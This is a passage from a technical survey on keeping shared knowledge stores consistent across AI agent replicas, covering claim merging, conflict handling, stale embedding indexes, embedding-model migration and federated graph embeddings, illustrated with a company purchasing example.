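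Hellerstein and Alvaro describe two ways to handle this. In a later version of the shopping cart, the checkout request lists every change the customer made, and a replica waits until it has processed them all. An agent could likewise attach to an order the identifiers of the updates behind its decision, so that a replica releases the order only after processing those updates. This guards against missing updates the agent knows about, but it would not have helped in Toronto, where the agent did not know about the new limit. The other way is to act first and compensate afterwards, as a shop does when it sells an item that turns out to be out of stock and sends an apology with a coupon. For order 311, that might mean asking the head of finance to approve the purchase late, or cancelling it if the supplier still allows that.

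## How incoming claims are matched, merged or kept in conflict

Set union makes replicas converge, but it treats two claims as the same only when they match exactly. Agents that work separately rarely choose the same words. The finance agent might write "purchase policy, approval limit, 5,000 euros" while the purchasing agent writes "buying rules, signature needed above, 5,000 euros", and union keeps both. If the limit changes and the finance agent corrects its own claim, the purchasing agent's claim stays in the store and still appears in search results.

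Union also produces errors when two different things share a name. Suppose the company buys laptops from a firm called Norvik in Oslo and office cleaning from an unrelated Norvik in Toronto. If agents identify both by name alone, the graph has a single Norvik, and the cleaning firm's failed credit check counts against the laptop supplier. This is a false merge, which joins two different claims or entities as if they were one.

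Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *MemGraphRAG*, describe how duplicates and contradictions get into graphs that language models build from documents. Because the model reads one passage at a time, it may create several unlinked nodes for the same entity, and searches that should pass through that entity stop short. It may also extract claims that conflict or only appear to. If one document gives Newton's birth year as 1643 and another gives 1645, at least one is wrong. Two undated claims may name different presidents of the United States, each correct for its own year. Claims that someone was born in Shanghai and in China are compatible. No single rule handles all three cases correctly. *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (2026) argues that every write should be a decision to add, update, merge, supersede, quarantine or reject, because a memory that only appends fills up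 with duplicates and contradictions that make retrieval worse.

### MELD's three signals

MELD, whose status layer the previous section described, makes this decision with a fixed procedure. When a claim b arrives, the replica compares it with claims it already holds. For a held claim a, Lovén and colleagues use three signals:

- Claim key (κ). The key of a claim x is H(canon(x) ‖ scope(x)), a hash of its normalised text together with its scope, such as the EU domain. κ is 1 if the two keys match and 0 otherwise.
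- Similarity (σ). This is the cosine between the embeddings of the two texts.
- Contradiction (χ). A natural-language-inference model, trained to judge whether one sentence supports or contradicts another, reports whether b contradicts a.

The key is exact and takes almost no compute, but independent agents seldom produce identical text. Similarity finds paraphrases but also gives high scores to contradictions, so the procedure needs the third signal. The procedure uses two similarity thresholds, 0.90 for merging claims and 0.12 for treating them as related.

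### The rules in order

The replica goes through the rules from the top and stops at the first that applies.

1. Reject b if it is stale or no longer active.
2. Insert b as a new claim if no active claim has the same key or a similarity of at least 0.12. Otherwise, pick a candidate a for the remaining rules: a claim with the same key if there is one, or else the most similar claim.
3. Record a conflict if b contradicts a. Both claims stay active, joined by a contradiction link.
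4. Merge if the keys match and the contexts are compatible, meaning the same scope, overlapping dates and similar freshness. Also merge if similarity is at least 0.90, the contexts are compatible and b's source has at least as much authority as a's.
5. Relate the claims in all other cases. Both stay active, with a link weighted by their similarity.

When a replica merges a paraphrase, it leaves the existing claim unchanged, stores the new wording as deprecated and links the two, so that searches return only one of them. Each decision produces a record, called a Patch, that lists the outcome, the affected claim and the tests behind the decision. Only a Patch can change the store, so an auditor can trace every merge.

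If the first candidate fails the context or authority test, the replica can try another active claim that passes all the tests for merging. It examines at most two pairs for each incoming claim, so a new claim that contradicts the third most similar claim in the store will enter without a contradiction link.

Lovén and colleagues illustrate the rules with the data-retention policy mentioned earlier. The EU replica already holds "Customer data must be retained for seven years" when three claims arrive.

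| Incoming claim | Scope | Similarity | Contradiction? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "We are required to retain customer data for seven years" | EU | 0.93 | no | merge |
| The same sentence | US | 0.93 | no | relate |
| "Customer data must be deleted after two years" | EU | 0.86 | yes | conflict |

The second claim has the same words as the first but belongs to another jurisdiction. If the replica merged it and the US later changed its rule, the store would no longer have a separate US claim to update. The third claim shows why the conflict rule uses the low threshold. When Lovén and colleagues applied the conflict rule only above 0.90, the procedure caught 23% of the contradictions in their test set. Lowering the threshold to 0.12 raised this to 96% without changing the number of false merges.

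The conflict rule applies regardless of scope. A US rule requiring deletion after two years would also get a contradiction link to the EU claim, although each may be valid where it applies. In MELD, a person or an authorised agent decides whether such a conflict matters.

### How often the procedure errs

Lovén and colleagues tested the verdicts on 104 pairs of claims built from 26 facts. Each fact had a paraphrase, an overlapping claim, a contradiction and an unrelated claim, so they knew the correct verdict for every pair. The counts below follow from the precision and recall they report.

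| Type of pair | Correct verdict | Correct, out of 26 | Other pairs that got this verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | merge | 20 | 1 |
| Overlapping claim | relate | 25 | 7 |
| Contradiction | conflict | 25 | 8 |
| Unrelated claim | no relation | 18 | 0 |

The procedure wrongly merged one of the 78 pairs that should have stayed apart, a false-merge rate of 0.013. With so few pairs, the 95% confidence interval extends up to 0.069. Even at 0.013, a store that compared 10,000 distinct claims with a near neighbour would wrongly merge about 130 of them. Other errors were much more common: the procedure left six of the 26 paraphrases as duplicates and raised eight false conflicts.

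Those counts depend on the merge threshold, so Lovén and colleagues varied it and plotted correct merges against false ones. The area under that curve (AUC) measures how well the procedure separates paraphrases from other pairs across thresholds. It was 0.968, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

The researchers also added the signals one at a time. With the key alone, the procedure merged none of the paraphrases. Adding similarity let it find paraphrases, but it also merged seven pairs wrongly. The contradiction test cut that to one, so the inference model is the main safeguard against wrong merges. When they replaced it with another model, the false-merge rate rose to between 0.026 and 0.038, depending on the embedding model. The threshold of 0.90 also depends on the embedding model, and it worked less well with one of the two alternatives they tried.

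Results may well be worse in practice, because the researchers set both thresholds on only nine pairs, which drew on the same facts as the test and included one of its pairs. All 104 pairs also had matching scopes, so the test provides little evidence about cases like the two Norviks. MELD's context test would separate those firms only if the agents had recorded them under different scopes.

A second sample used 48 pairs from existing text, including eight that the researchers turned into contradictions by swapping a value. The inference model caught all eight but also flagged about 13 harmless pairs. With only eight contradictions tested, the true miss rate could still be nearly a third.

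A false merge in MELD doesn't delete any text, but searches skip the deprecated claim, and MELD can't detect the mistake by itself. Because a claim's status can only rise, nobody can mark the claim active again. To undo the merge, someone has to publish it as a new claim, and unless the wording or scope changes, the same tests will probably merge it again.

### What merging does for retrieval

Lovén and colleagues tested whether agents lose anything by merging separate memories. They used 200 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset of questions whose answers combine facts from several Wikipedia paragraphs. For each question, they divided the relevant paragraphs among three agents' stores and added paraphrased duplicates of half the material. They then merged the stores and measured recall, the share of the needed facts that appeared in the first five search results.

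| Store | Recall in the first five results | Active items searched |
|---|---|---|
| Merged by MELD | 0.630 | 38.2 |
| Central store without MELD | 0.619 | 38.6 |
| Plain union | 0.595 | 42.9 |

MELD and the central store performed about equally. The difference was 0.011, and its 90% confidence interval (−0.001 to 0.024) is well inside the 0.05 margin the researchers set in advance. MELD's lead over union is small but statistically clear (95% interval 0.017 to 0.053). Union did worse because several wordings of one fact can fill the first five places and push out other facts. Deleting exact copies didn't help because the duplicates were paraphrases.

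MELD's advantage over union depends on how much the agents' knowledge overlaps and how many results the agents read. In a separate sweep, union matched MELD at 0.714 when the stores had no duplicates, but fell to 0.644 when three quarters of the material overlapped. With 20 results instead of five, the difference disappeared. On 40 questions about long chat histories, MELD scored 0.675, union 0.650 and the central store 0.575, but with 20 results union was slightly ahead of MELD.

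Lovén and colleagues obtained the same recall with five language models because the search takes place before the model sees anything, so the five results aren't separate confirmations. Recall measures only whether the search returns the right passages, so a store full of well-organised false claims could score just as highly.

### Why the merged graph depends on delivery order

Each recall run delivered the claims in one fixed order, but MELD can produce a different graph if the same claims arrive in another order, because similarity isn't transitive. Suppose three wordings of the approval rule, A, B and C, have the same scope and authority and don't contradict each other. Their similarities are 0.92 between A and B, 0.91 between B and C, and 0.85 between A and C.

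| Delivery order | First claim | Second claim | Third claim | Active at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A inserted | B merges into A | C only linked to A, at 0.85 | A and C |
| B, A, C | B inserted | A merges into B | C merges into B, at 0.91 | B |

In the first order, B is already deprecated when C arrives, so the replica can't use B as a candidate. Every step follows the rules, but one replica ends with two active claims and the other with one.

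This is consistent with the convergence of statuses, which holds for replicas that have received the same status links. Here the two orders of arrival generate different links. Suppose Lisbon receives A first and deprecates B, while Toronto receives B first and deprecates A. Once the offices exchange links, their statuses agree, but MELD's status rule marks both wordings deprecated on both replicas, so a search for active claims returns neither.

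Lovén and colleagues measured the effect by delivering the same claims in 200 random orders. In the retention example, 91 orders reproduced the intended graph. In the other 109, the US sentence arrived before the EU paraphrase. Because the two have identical text, the US sentence was the paraphrase's closest match, but it failed the scope test, so the replica linked the paraphrase instead of merging it. This seems inconsistent with the described procedure, which lets a replica try a second candidate and should therefore have found the original EU claim.

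With 16 claims, the 200 orders produced 177 different graphs, and no graph occurred more than four times. The claims that remained active also varied, as did the search results for every test question. Two agents could therefore receive the same claims in different orders and get different answers from their replicas. Lovén and colleagues suggest rerunning the procedure on the full set of claims once replicas agree on that set, but leave this for future work.

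### Keeping every claim until someone reads

*StateFuse* (Volkov, Li and Luo, 2026) avoids order dependence by postponing the decision. Its store keeps a permanent history of claims, evidence, retractions and agents' decisions, and replicas merge these histories by set union. Merging involves no judgement about meaning, so the order of delivery can't change the result.

StateFuse interprets claims when an agent reads them. A registry specifies whether each relation allows one value or several, and how to normalise values so that "EUR 5000" and "5,000 euros" count as equal. The replica drops retracted claims and groups the rest by subject and relation. If a single-valued relation has two different values, the agent gets an explicit conflict listing both. In the previous section, the merged store named both Inês Duarte and Paul Tremblay as head of finance without flagging a conflict. StateFuse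 would flag one, provided someone had registered the post as single-valued.

A component called a resolver then chooses a value or abstains. It affects only that reader's answer and can't alter the history, so the same conflict can be handled differently for a report on past spending and for a payment order.

StateFuse finds conflicts by comparing values under the same subject and relation, so it would not compare a claim under "purchase policy, approval limit" with one under "buying rules, signature needed above". For it to detect conflicts between paraphrased claims like these, agents have to agree on names first, or a procedure like MELD's has to match the claims.

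#### Retracting a claim that hasn't arrived

Agents can retract a claim in two ways. Each claim has an exact identifier, id(c), which belongs to that one assertion, and a semantic handle, ref(c), which the store derives from the subject, relation and value. Every agent that asserts the same thing produces the same handle. If C is the set of all claims in the history, and R_id and R_ref are the sets of retracted identifiers and handles, the active claims are

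A = {c ∈ C : id(c) ∉ R_id and ref(c) ∉ R_ref}.

Suppose the finance agent in Lisbon learns that a memo giving the limit as 50,000 is wrong. An agent in Toronto has already written that claim, but the Lisbon agent hasn't received it. The Lisbon agent doesn't know the claim's identifier, but it can work out the handle and retract that, so the claim is already inactive when it arrives. A removal in an observed-remove set would have left the claim active, because it covers only copies already received.

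Volkov and colleagues compared the two methods on 13 correction tasks. Handles worked in all 13. Exact identifiers worked in ten and failed in three where the agent didn't have the identifier. This result follows almost directly from how they set up the tasks, but it confirms that handles allow some corrections that identifiers can't express.

A drawback of handles is that retracting one suppresses every later claim with the same content, however good the new evidence. If an agent retracts "Norvik is an approved supplier" in March and Norvik regains approval in June, the new claim stays inactive unless its handle differs, for instance because the value includes a date. Retracting by identifier avoids this, so it is probably better for facts that may become true again.

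#### Accuracy, abstention and confident mistakes

Volkov and colleagues tested StateFuse on 282 questions with conflicting facts from MemoryAgentBench, a public benchmark for agent memory. StateFuse reached 97.5% accuracy, as did a plain list of all values, a raw log and a store that overwrites old values. They tied because the correct answer was usually the most recent fact, which overwriting preserves. StateFuse and the plain list showed the reader every conflict, while the raw log and the overwriting store showed none.

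The researchers then made the resolver more cautious, so that it abstained when the candidates were close. Accuracy fell to 64.9%, because the benchmark counts an abstention on these questions as a failure. The share of confident wrong answers fell only from 2.5% to 2.1%. The cautious resolver gave 92 fewer correct answers and one fewer wrong answer.

A second experiment, using 50 synthetic tasks in which an agent acted on what it had read, gave the opposite result. Every method had the same budget for checking facts before the agent acted. With the overwriting store, 40% of the agent's actions were confident mistakes. With a cautious resolver, every store that had kept the alternatives reached 100% success. Keeping the alternatives accounted for only part of the improvement, because 20% of actions were still confidently wrong when StateFuse used a resolver that always picked a value. The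 plain list matched StateFuse exactly in both settings, so the experiment supports keeping conflicting values but gives no reason to prefer StateFuse's way of presenting them.

### Deciding at the moment of writing

If the store leaves a conflict open, every reader has to settle it again. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LatticeMind*, therefore settle it when an agent writes, and keep a record of the losing claim. Each item has one of four statuses:

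- Proposed: every item starts here.
- Contested: a check has found a conflict, or a stronger claim has beaten this one but the store keeps it visible.
- Confirmed: the store currently trusts the item.
- Superseded: another claim has replaced the item, and this status is final.

A program first looks for mechanical conflicts, such as circular dependencies or two bookings of one resource at the same time. A language model then classifies what remains. If two claims about the same fact disagree, it keeps one. If two sensible plans conflict, it keeps both and requests a new plan.

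LatticeMind's version for tracking software projects uses fixed scores before it consults a language model. A code change scores 60, an observation of the running system 40, a person's note 12 and an observation marked as stale 4, with 40 more for any claim tied to a recorded code commit. The claim with the higher score wins, or the newer claim if the scores are equal. The model decides only if neither rule settles the conflict. These rules are easy to audit, but they can favor stale claims. A stale observation tied to a commit scores 44, which beats a current observation of the running system without one, at 40.

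Zhou and colleagues report their strongest result on ConflictBank, where sources disagree and one answer is correct. Three agents each read one source, under labels that gave no hint of its authority. LatticeMind answered 73 of 75 questions correctly (0.97). A single agent that read all three sources scored 0.63, majority vote scored 0.61, and simple pooling of the agents' findings scored 0.32. In a smaller run of 50 questions, accuracy fell from 0.96 to 0.84 without the mechanical check and to 0.82 without the language model's decision.

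These results come from one model and a small sample. The sources also appeared in the same order in every example, so their position may have been a clue. Zhou and colleagues reply that hiding the sources' names lowered LatticeMind's score by only two points, but that test left the order unchanged. LatticeMind did less well on tasks that weren't about choosing between claims. It scored 0.80 on a travel-planning test, where a single agent scored 0.97, and 0.51 on tracking changes in real software projects, where a plain summary scored 0.61.

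LatticeMind also relies on a central program to apply status changes. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) describes a stricter arrangement in Memory-R1, where only one manager agent may change the memory. Both systems avoid conflicting decisions by not allowing independent writes. If several replicas each used their own language model as judge, the judges could reach different verdicts on the same pair of claims.

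### When to settle a conflict

Settling conflicts early makes a store easier to use. Wu and colleagues compare documents as they build their graph and discard the claim with weaker support. When they switched this step off, accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 69.4% to 66.95%. In their example, the system keeps 1643 as Newton's year of birth and discards 1645. If the second document had said 1642, discarding it would have been a mistake, because Newton was born on 25 December 1642 by the calendar then used in England, which is 4 January 1643 by the modern one.

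Simple rules for early resolution are especially prone to this kind of error. *FadeMem* (2026) describes a memory that weakens an older claim whenever a newer one contradicts it, multiplying the older claim's strength by exp(−ρ · d), where ρ sets how strong the effect is and d rises from 0 to 1 with the difference in age. This works for a changed address, but, as with last-writer-wins, a new claim based on an outdated memo would weaken a correct older claim. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes facts that have changed, claims that were wrong from the start and facts that hold in different contexts, and warns against applying a newest-wins rule to all three.

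Keeping the losing claim guards against such mistakes, and its text takes little space. Searching and comparing claims is the larger burden. In one of Lovén and colleagues' simulations, 128 agents published the same 26 facts, leaving 3,328 active items under plain union and 26 under MELD. MELD takes about 3.8 milliseconds to scan 1,000 active claims, so at a few thousand claims the scan takes as long as the contradiction test, unless the store uses a faster index. StateFuse must interpret its whole history to build a current view. It can compress that history, but the compressed version preserves only what readers can see now, and an auditor may need more. A reasonable compromise is to remove settled claims from ordinary searches but keep them in the record, as MELD and LatticeMind do.

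Abstaining is harder to justify as a general policy. On the 282 benchmark questions, abstaining would have been worthwhile only if one wrong answer did more harm than 92 correct answers did good. It worked in the synthetic tasks because the latest value was often wrong and the agent could check before acting. Purchasing is probably more like the synthetic tasks, since someone can phone the finance office, but each call takes time.

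An agent can abstain less often if it does so only when the conflict affects what it should do. Suppose the store holds approval limits of both 5,000 and 7,500 euros. An order for 3,000 can go out unsigned under either limit, and one for 9,000 needs a signature under both. Only an order between the two limits, such as order 311 at 7,000, has to wait until someone finds out which limit is right. The agent can make this distinction only if the store still has both values.

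## How embeddings fall out of step with the knowledge they index

Keeping both values of a disputed claim helps only if agents can find them, and agents usually find claims through the embedding index. The index holds vectors computed from the claims, so every change to the graph leaves it out of date until a program updates it. Two replicas can therefore hold identical graphs while their agents retrieve different claims from them.

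### From a changed claim to a changed vector

Suppose the finance agent in Lisbon replaces the claim that the approval limit is 10,000 euros with a new claim that it is 5,000. The graph changes at once, but a model still has to encode the new claim, and the index has to add the new vector and delete the old one. The times below are invented, but any system that runs these steps separately goes through the same stages.

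| Time | Step | Limit in the graph | Vectors in the index | Limit returned by a similarity search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:04 | none | 10,000 | old | 10,000 |
| 09:05 | agent writes the new claim | 5,000 | old | 10,000 |
| 09:06 | model encodes it | 5,000 | old | 10,000 |
| 09:07 | index adds the new vector | 5,000 | old and new | both |
| 09:08 | index deletes the old vector | 5,000 | new | 5,000 |

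From 09:05 to 09:07, an agent that searches by similarity gets the old limit, while an agent that follows the links from order 311 gets the new one. For the next minute the search returns both, and either may come first because their wording is almost the same. If the program deletes the old vector before adding the new one, the search returns neither for a time. This is probably worse, because a similarity search always returns the closest claims it has, perhaps one about delivery addresses, and the agent may conclude that there is no limit.

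What the agent reads also depends on what the index stores with each vector. If it stores a copy of the text, the agent reads "10,000 euros" with no sign that anything has changed. If it stores only the claim's identifier, the agent fetches the claim from the graph, sees that it has been superseded and can discard it. The agent can then find the new claim only if the graph links the superseded claim to its replacement.

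An encoding job may also crash, and then the mismatch lasts until someone compares the graph with the index. The comparison takes little computation if each vector's record includes the claim's identifier, a hash of the encoded text and the name of the model. A periodic job can list the claims that have no vector and the vectors that no longer match an active claim, much as replicas compare digests to find missing updates. Toronto's index needs its own check because it goes through the same stages after the update arrives there.

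### Which stale vectors to replace first

Some stores edit a claim under its existing identifier, so the old vector leads to the new text. The harm then depends on whether the old vector still comes up for the right questions. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Code Changes Need Re-embedding?*, studied this in ten software projects, with 2,366 functions and 8,936 real edits. For each function they computed a displacement,

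δ = 1 − cos(E(x_first), E(x_last)),

where E(x_first) is the embedding of the text before the first edit and E(x_last) is the embedding after the last. They then replaced the old vector with the new one and checked whether this changed which relevant functions appeared in the top ten results for any test query.

How far a function's embedding moved was, on its own, a poor guide to whether search results changed. Among functions that had moved more than the project's median and already appeared in the results of at least three queries, between 23% and 56% changed a result, depending on the project. In six of the seven projects with enough data, functions that had moved little and appeared in no results never changed one. But in one project, recall for a query fell from 1 to 0.5 after an edit that moved a function by only 0.02. In another case, four edits moved a function by a total of 0.18,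 none by more than 0.11, and the search lost the function only at the fourth, so a rule that judges each edit separately could miss the loss.

Zhao and colleagues also tested what to do when there is time to re-encode only some functions. They ranked the functions in several ways, re-encoded the first 30%, and counted the queries whose recall was at least 0.1 lower than with a fully updated index.

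| Re-encoded first | Queries harmed, average over ten projects |
|---|---|
| Functions with the most substantive edits | 4.0% |
| Functions that appear in the most search results | 6.0% |
| Random choice | 7.3% |
| Most recently edited functions | 7.6% |
| Functions with the largest displacement | 3.1% |

The last row is only a benchmark, because nobody knows the displacement before computing the new embedding. Putting the newest edits first did slightly worse than chance because the latest edits were often small final steps in a longer series. Combining edit history with three other signals brought no measurable improvement. The safest way to reduce encoding work was to skip any function whose text was identical to the indexed version, usually because someone had reversed an edit. In the project with the most reversals, this avoided 49.2% of the encoding work at no risk.

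These results come from code, and edit history may be less predictive for claims. The measure also gives every query equal weight. In a purchasing store, a new approval limit should take priority over new canteen hours, no matter how often the hours change.

### Why different model versions can't share an index

When operators replace the embedding model, every stored vector becomes outdated at once, even if no claim has changed. Training places similar texts close together, which constrains the angles between vectors but not the orientation of the whole collection. Two versions of a model can therefore give the same similarity for every pair of texts and still represent each text with unrelated numbers.

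The three vectors from the first section show the problem. Suppose the new version's vectors are the old ones rotated 90 degrees clockwise, so that (x, y) becomes (y, −x).

| Text | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Question about signing off a laptop order | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.6, −0.8) |
| Claim about the approval limit | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.8, −0.6) |
| Claim about canteen hours | (0.6, −0.8) | (−0.8, −0.6) |

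The scores below are cosines, as before.

| Version used for the question | Version used for the claims | Score of the approval limit | Score of canteen hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| old | old | 0.96 | 0 |
| new | new | 0.96 | 0 |
| new | old | −0.28 | 1 |
| old | new | 0.28 | −1 |

When the question and the index use the same version, the scores are the same for either version, because rotating two vectors together leaves the angle between them unchanged. Searching the old index with a question embedded by the new version ranks canteen hours first with a perfect score. Searching the new index with a question embedded by the old version gives the right order, but only by luck, since an anticlockwise rotation would have swapped these two results.

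A half-converted index is no safer. Suppose it holds a new vector for the approval limit and an old one for canteen hours. A question about the limit, embedded with the new version, scores 0.96 against the limit and 1 against canteen hours, so the search ranks canteen hours first and reports no error. Real versions differ by more than a rotation. Some produce vectors with a different number of entries, which makes the comparison fail outright and the problem easier to notice.

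### Three ways to change the model

- Full re-encoding: operators build a second index with the new model while the old one keeps answering, then test it and switch over. Until the switch, agents get the old model's results.
- Two parallel indexes: during the transition, the system encodes each question with both models, searches both indexes and merges the results. This needs about twice the serving capacity. Merging by rank is safer than merging by score, because different models may use different ranges of scores.
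- A learned mapping: the old index stays, and a small function converts each new question vector into the old space.

*Drift-Adapter* (Vejendla, 2025) tested the third option. The method re-encodes a sample of stored items with the new model, so that each has a new vector b as well as its old vector a. It then fits a function g that minimises the average of ‖g(b) − a‖². At query time, the new model encodes the question, g converts the vector, and the system searches the old index. In the rotation example, g would turn each vector back by 90 degrees, and the search would be exact.

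For real models, Vejendla tried a rotation, a simple linear map with a shift, and a small neural network, each fitted on 20,000 items from a database of a million. On three text collections, these mappings recovered 95 to 99% of the new model's recall and added less than 10 microseconds per query. They worked less well when the old and new models had little in common. In an upgrade from averaged word vectors to a modern text model, the best mapping recovered 71.5% of the new model's recall.

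Without any mapping, recall on the three text collections was 59 to 72% of the new model's. That looks too high for unrelated embedding spaces, and the two text models produce vectors of 384 and 768 numbers, so the comparison must have involved some conversion. Vejendla's estimates for re-encoding a million items are also hard to reconcile, at about 100 GPU-hours in one comparison and 0.5 to 1 GPU-hour in another. The claimed hundredfold saving depends on the higher estimate.

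### Reusing an old index postpones the cost

Vejendla's 95 to 99% measures agreement with the new model's own nearest neighbours. An operator also needs to know whether a mapped search returns better results than keeping the old model. There is reason to doubt that it does, because the target for g is the old model's vector, so a perfect mapping would return exactly what the old model returns.

*When the Bill Falls* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026), from the same team as the code study, tested five kinds of mapping on 15 pairs of models. In a typical upgrade, the old model had a recall of 0.834 and the new one 0.881. A mapping therefore needed 94.7% of the new model's recall to match the old model, but the rotation reached only 46.8% and the best mapping 64%. Mappings beat the old model in only one of the 15 pairs, and their largest gain there was 0.0044, below the 0.005 that the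 researchers had chosen in advance as the smallest difference worth counting.

The results probably differ from Vejendla's because the tests differed. Vejendla used documents as queries and counted the new model's nearest neighbours as the correct answers. For text, Zhao and colleagues mostly used search questions, with passages already judged relevant as the correct answers. On one pair of code models, their rotation did recover 98% of the new model's recall, but the old model already achieved 99.9%.

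Another method, window re-ranking, worked better in tests. For each question, the system takes 50 candidates from the old index, encodes any that lack a new vector, and ranks them with the new model. A background job gradually encodes everything else. In the same typical upgrade, this method had re-encoded 26.4% of a million passages by the time it had answered the test questions, with recall within 0.0023 of the new model's. A rebuild had encoded only 3% by then and was still returning the old model's results. The drawback is a delay for each question, since encoding 50 documents took 31 to 187 milliseconds.

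None of these methods avoids re-encoding, because operators can retire the old index only when every item has a new vector. Zhao and colleagues point out that this follows from the definition of a completed migration and isn't an experimental result. Vejendla also lists the need to re-encode as a limitation of the mapping. Reuse changes when operators re-encode the items and what agents retrieve in the meantime.

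For many agent stores, a plain rebuild is probably the best choice. Zhao and colleagues' code collection had 45,773 functions and almost as many queries, and windows of 50 candidates touched every function, so no re-encoding could be postponed. Busy agents would similarly touch every claim in a small store. Even at Vejendla's higher estimate, re-encoding 10,000 claims would take about one GPU-hour. If Lisbon switches models before Toronto, the two offices should exchange questions and claims as text, because Toronto can't use Lisbon's vectors.

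### Vectors that several parties train together

The vectors so far each come from one text and a fixed model. In knowledge graph embedding, the vectors are learned from the graph itself, so an entity's vector depends on the facts around it. TransE, one of the simplest methods, treats a relation as a step from the subject to the object. It scores a triple with subject h, relation r and object t as

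f(h, r, t) = −‖h + r − t‖,

so a score closer to zero means a more plausible triple. In an example from Pons, Escolano and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Knowledge Graph Embedding*, adding the vector for "capital of" to the vector for Paris gives a point whose nearest entity is France. Agents can use such scores to suggest links that nobody has recorded.

Several organisations can train these vectors together without showing each other their claims. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *FedE*, describe a method in which each party keeps its triples and relation vectors private and shares only its entity vectors. Training proceeds in rounds:

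1. A server sends each party the current vectors for its entities.
2. The parties that take part in the round train on their own triples for a few passes, which changes both their entity and their relation vectors.
3. These parties return their entity vectors, and the server averages them.

For an entity e held by a set of parties C_e, the average is

e_new = (1 / |C_e|) · Σ e_c, summed over the parties c in C_e,

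where e_c is party c's version of the vector. On two datasets, each split among three parties, this improved the ranking of missing links by 5.7% and 14.2% compared with each party training alone. The gain comes from letting one party's facts influence another's vectors, but that influence can also do harm.

Suppose two companies both have Norvik in their graphs. The first has recorded that Norvik is based in Oslo. In its embeddings, the vector for "based in" is (1, 0), Oslo is at (1, 0) and Bergen is at (1, 2). The second company has neither city in its graph. When it adds new contracts, training moves its copy of Norvik to (0, 2.4). The first company's copy stays at (0, 0), because adding the "based in" vector to it already gives Oslo's position.

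| | First company's vector for Norvik | Score for Oslo | Score for Bergen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the average | (0, 0) | 0 | −2 |
| After the average | (0, 1.2) | −1.2 | −0.8 |

The first company's best answer changes from Oslo to Bergen, although none of its own claims have changed. Averaging moves Norvik but not the two cities, because it changes only the vectors of entities that the parties share (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2023, *Quantifying and Defending against Privacy Threats on Federated Knowledge Graph Embedding*). In the next round, the first company's training will pull Norvik back towards a position that fits Oslo. Repeated rounds may find positions that suit both graphs, but local training can diverge from the shared result when the parties' graphs differ (*Communication-Efficient Federated Knowledge Graph Embedding with Entity-Wise Top-K Sparsification*, 2024). A malicious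 party could also shift a shared entity's vector on purpose.

A new entity can displace an old answer, so freezing the existing vectors wouldn't solve the problem. In an example from Pons and colleagues, Italy is added to the graph and its vector is closer than France's to the point for "Paris, capital of", though no existing vector has moved. They found that tests which leave new entities out of the possible answers can overstate performance by up to 25%.

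### What replicas of a learned space can agree on

A text embedding depends only on the claim's text and the model, so eventual consistency means that replicas with the same claims and the same model have the same vectors, apart from rounding, once they finish encoding. Large indexes usually search approximately, so results may still differ slightly between replicas.

Jointly trained vectors also depend on their random starting values and on when the parties averaged them. The claims alone don't determine the vectors, because rotating every vector in a TransE space leaves every score unchanged: ‖Rh + Rr − Rt‖ = ‖h + r − t‖ for any rotation R. Two replicas that train separately could therefore have different vectors but score every triple identically. If the rotation between them negated every vector, every average would be zero and the merged space would be useless. FedE reduces this risk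 by giving all parties the same starting vectors and sending them the shared averages in each round, but it needs a server.

*Personalized Federated Knowledge Graph Embedding with Client-Wise Relation Graph* (2024) describes peer-to-peer methods, in which parties exchange updates directly. Without a server, merging has to give the same result in any order, but the result of averaging in pairs depends on the order. Gillespie (2026), in *Conflict-Free Replicated Data Types for Neural Network Model Merging*, tested 26 ways of merging neural networks, including averaging their weights, and found none that was all three of commutative, associative and idempotent.

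Gillespie's solution replicates the contributions and computes the merged result from them. Replicas combine their sets of contributions by union, as they do with claims. Each replica then sorts its set in a fixed order and runs the merge from the beginning. In Gillespie's tests, all 26 methods converged when used this way. The proof assumes that every replica uses the same processor instructions, software versions and rounding, or a number format that gives identical results everywhere. Replicas must also store the separate contributions, which takes more space than storing one average.

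This guarantees agreement about a given set of contributions, but joint training takes many rounds, and each party starts the next round from its current average. If updates arrive at different times, the parties start from different averages and produce different contributions. MELD's merge decisions similarly depend on timing. Replicas can eventually agree on one set of vectors, but that set may differ from the one they would have reached with different timing or by training on all the claims together.

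A simpler arrangement doesn't allow independent changes to the vectors. One trainer publishes numbered versions of the whole embedding space, and each replica keeps the highest-numbered one. An agent can then refuse to compare vectors whose version numbers differ.

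## How stale and contradictory knowledge affects reasoning

An agent draws conclusions from the claims it happens to read. In a replicated store, those claims may be outdated, arrive in the wrong order or contradict each other, and each fault leads to a different kind of mistake.

### Four faulty views of a store

Suppose the company has a travel budget of 10,000 euros and an equipment budget of 5,000, and the finance agent moves 4,000 from travel to equipment. An agent that reads the store around that time can go wrong in four ways.

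- An old value: the agent reads 5,000 for equipment after the transfer and turns down an order that the company can now afford.
- A correction without the claim it corrects: Norvik quotes 700 euros for a laptop, and an agent adds a note that the latest quote excludes 23% tax. If the note reaches a replica before the quote does, a reader may apply it to an older quote of 861 euros that already included tax, and arrive at 1,059.
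- A mixture of two moments: the agent reads the travel budget before the transfer and the equipment budget after it. It adds 10,000 and 9,000 to get 19,000, although the total was 15,000 throughout.
- Two decisions that are each valid alone but not together: two agents see 9,000 left for equipment. One releases an order for 7,000 and the other an order for 6,000, so the company overspends by 4,000. Database researchers call this write skew. Each agent adds a record of its own order, so neither overwrites anything and a check for overwritten values finds no fault.

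*Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, describes such failures as the loss of consistency and isolation. Consistency here means that the combined effects of all agents' actions are compatible, which is close to what earlier sections called coherence. Isolation means that each agent works as if it were alone. In its strongest common form, serializability, the outcome must match one in which the agents acted one after another in some order. The two equipment orders fail this test because whichever agent went second would have seen too little money left. The mixed total also fails because, in any such order, no agent acts in the middle of another's transfer.

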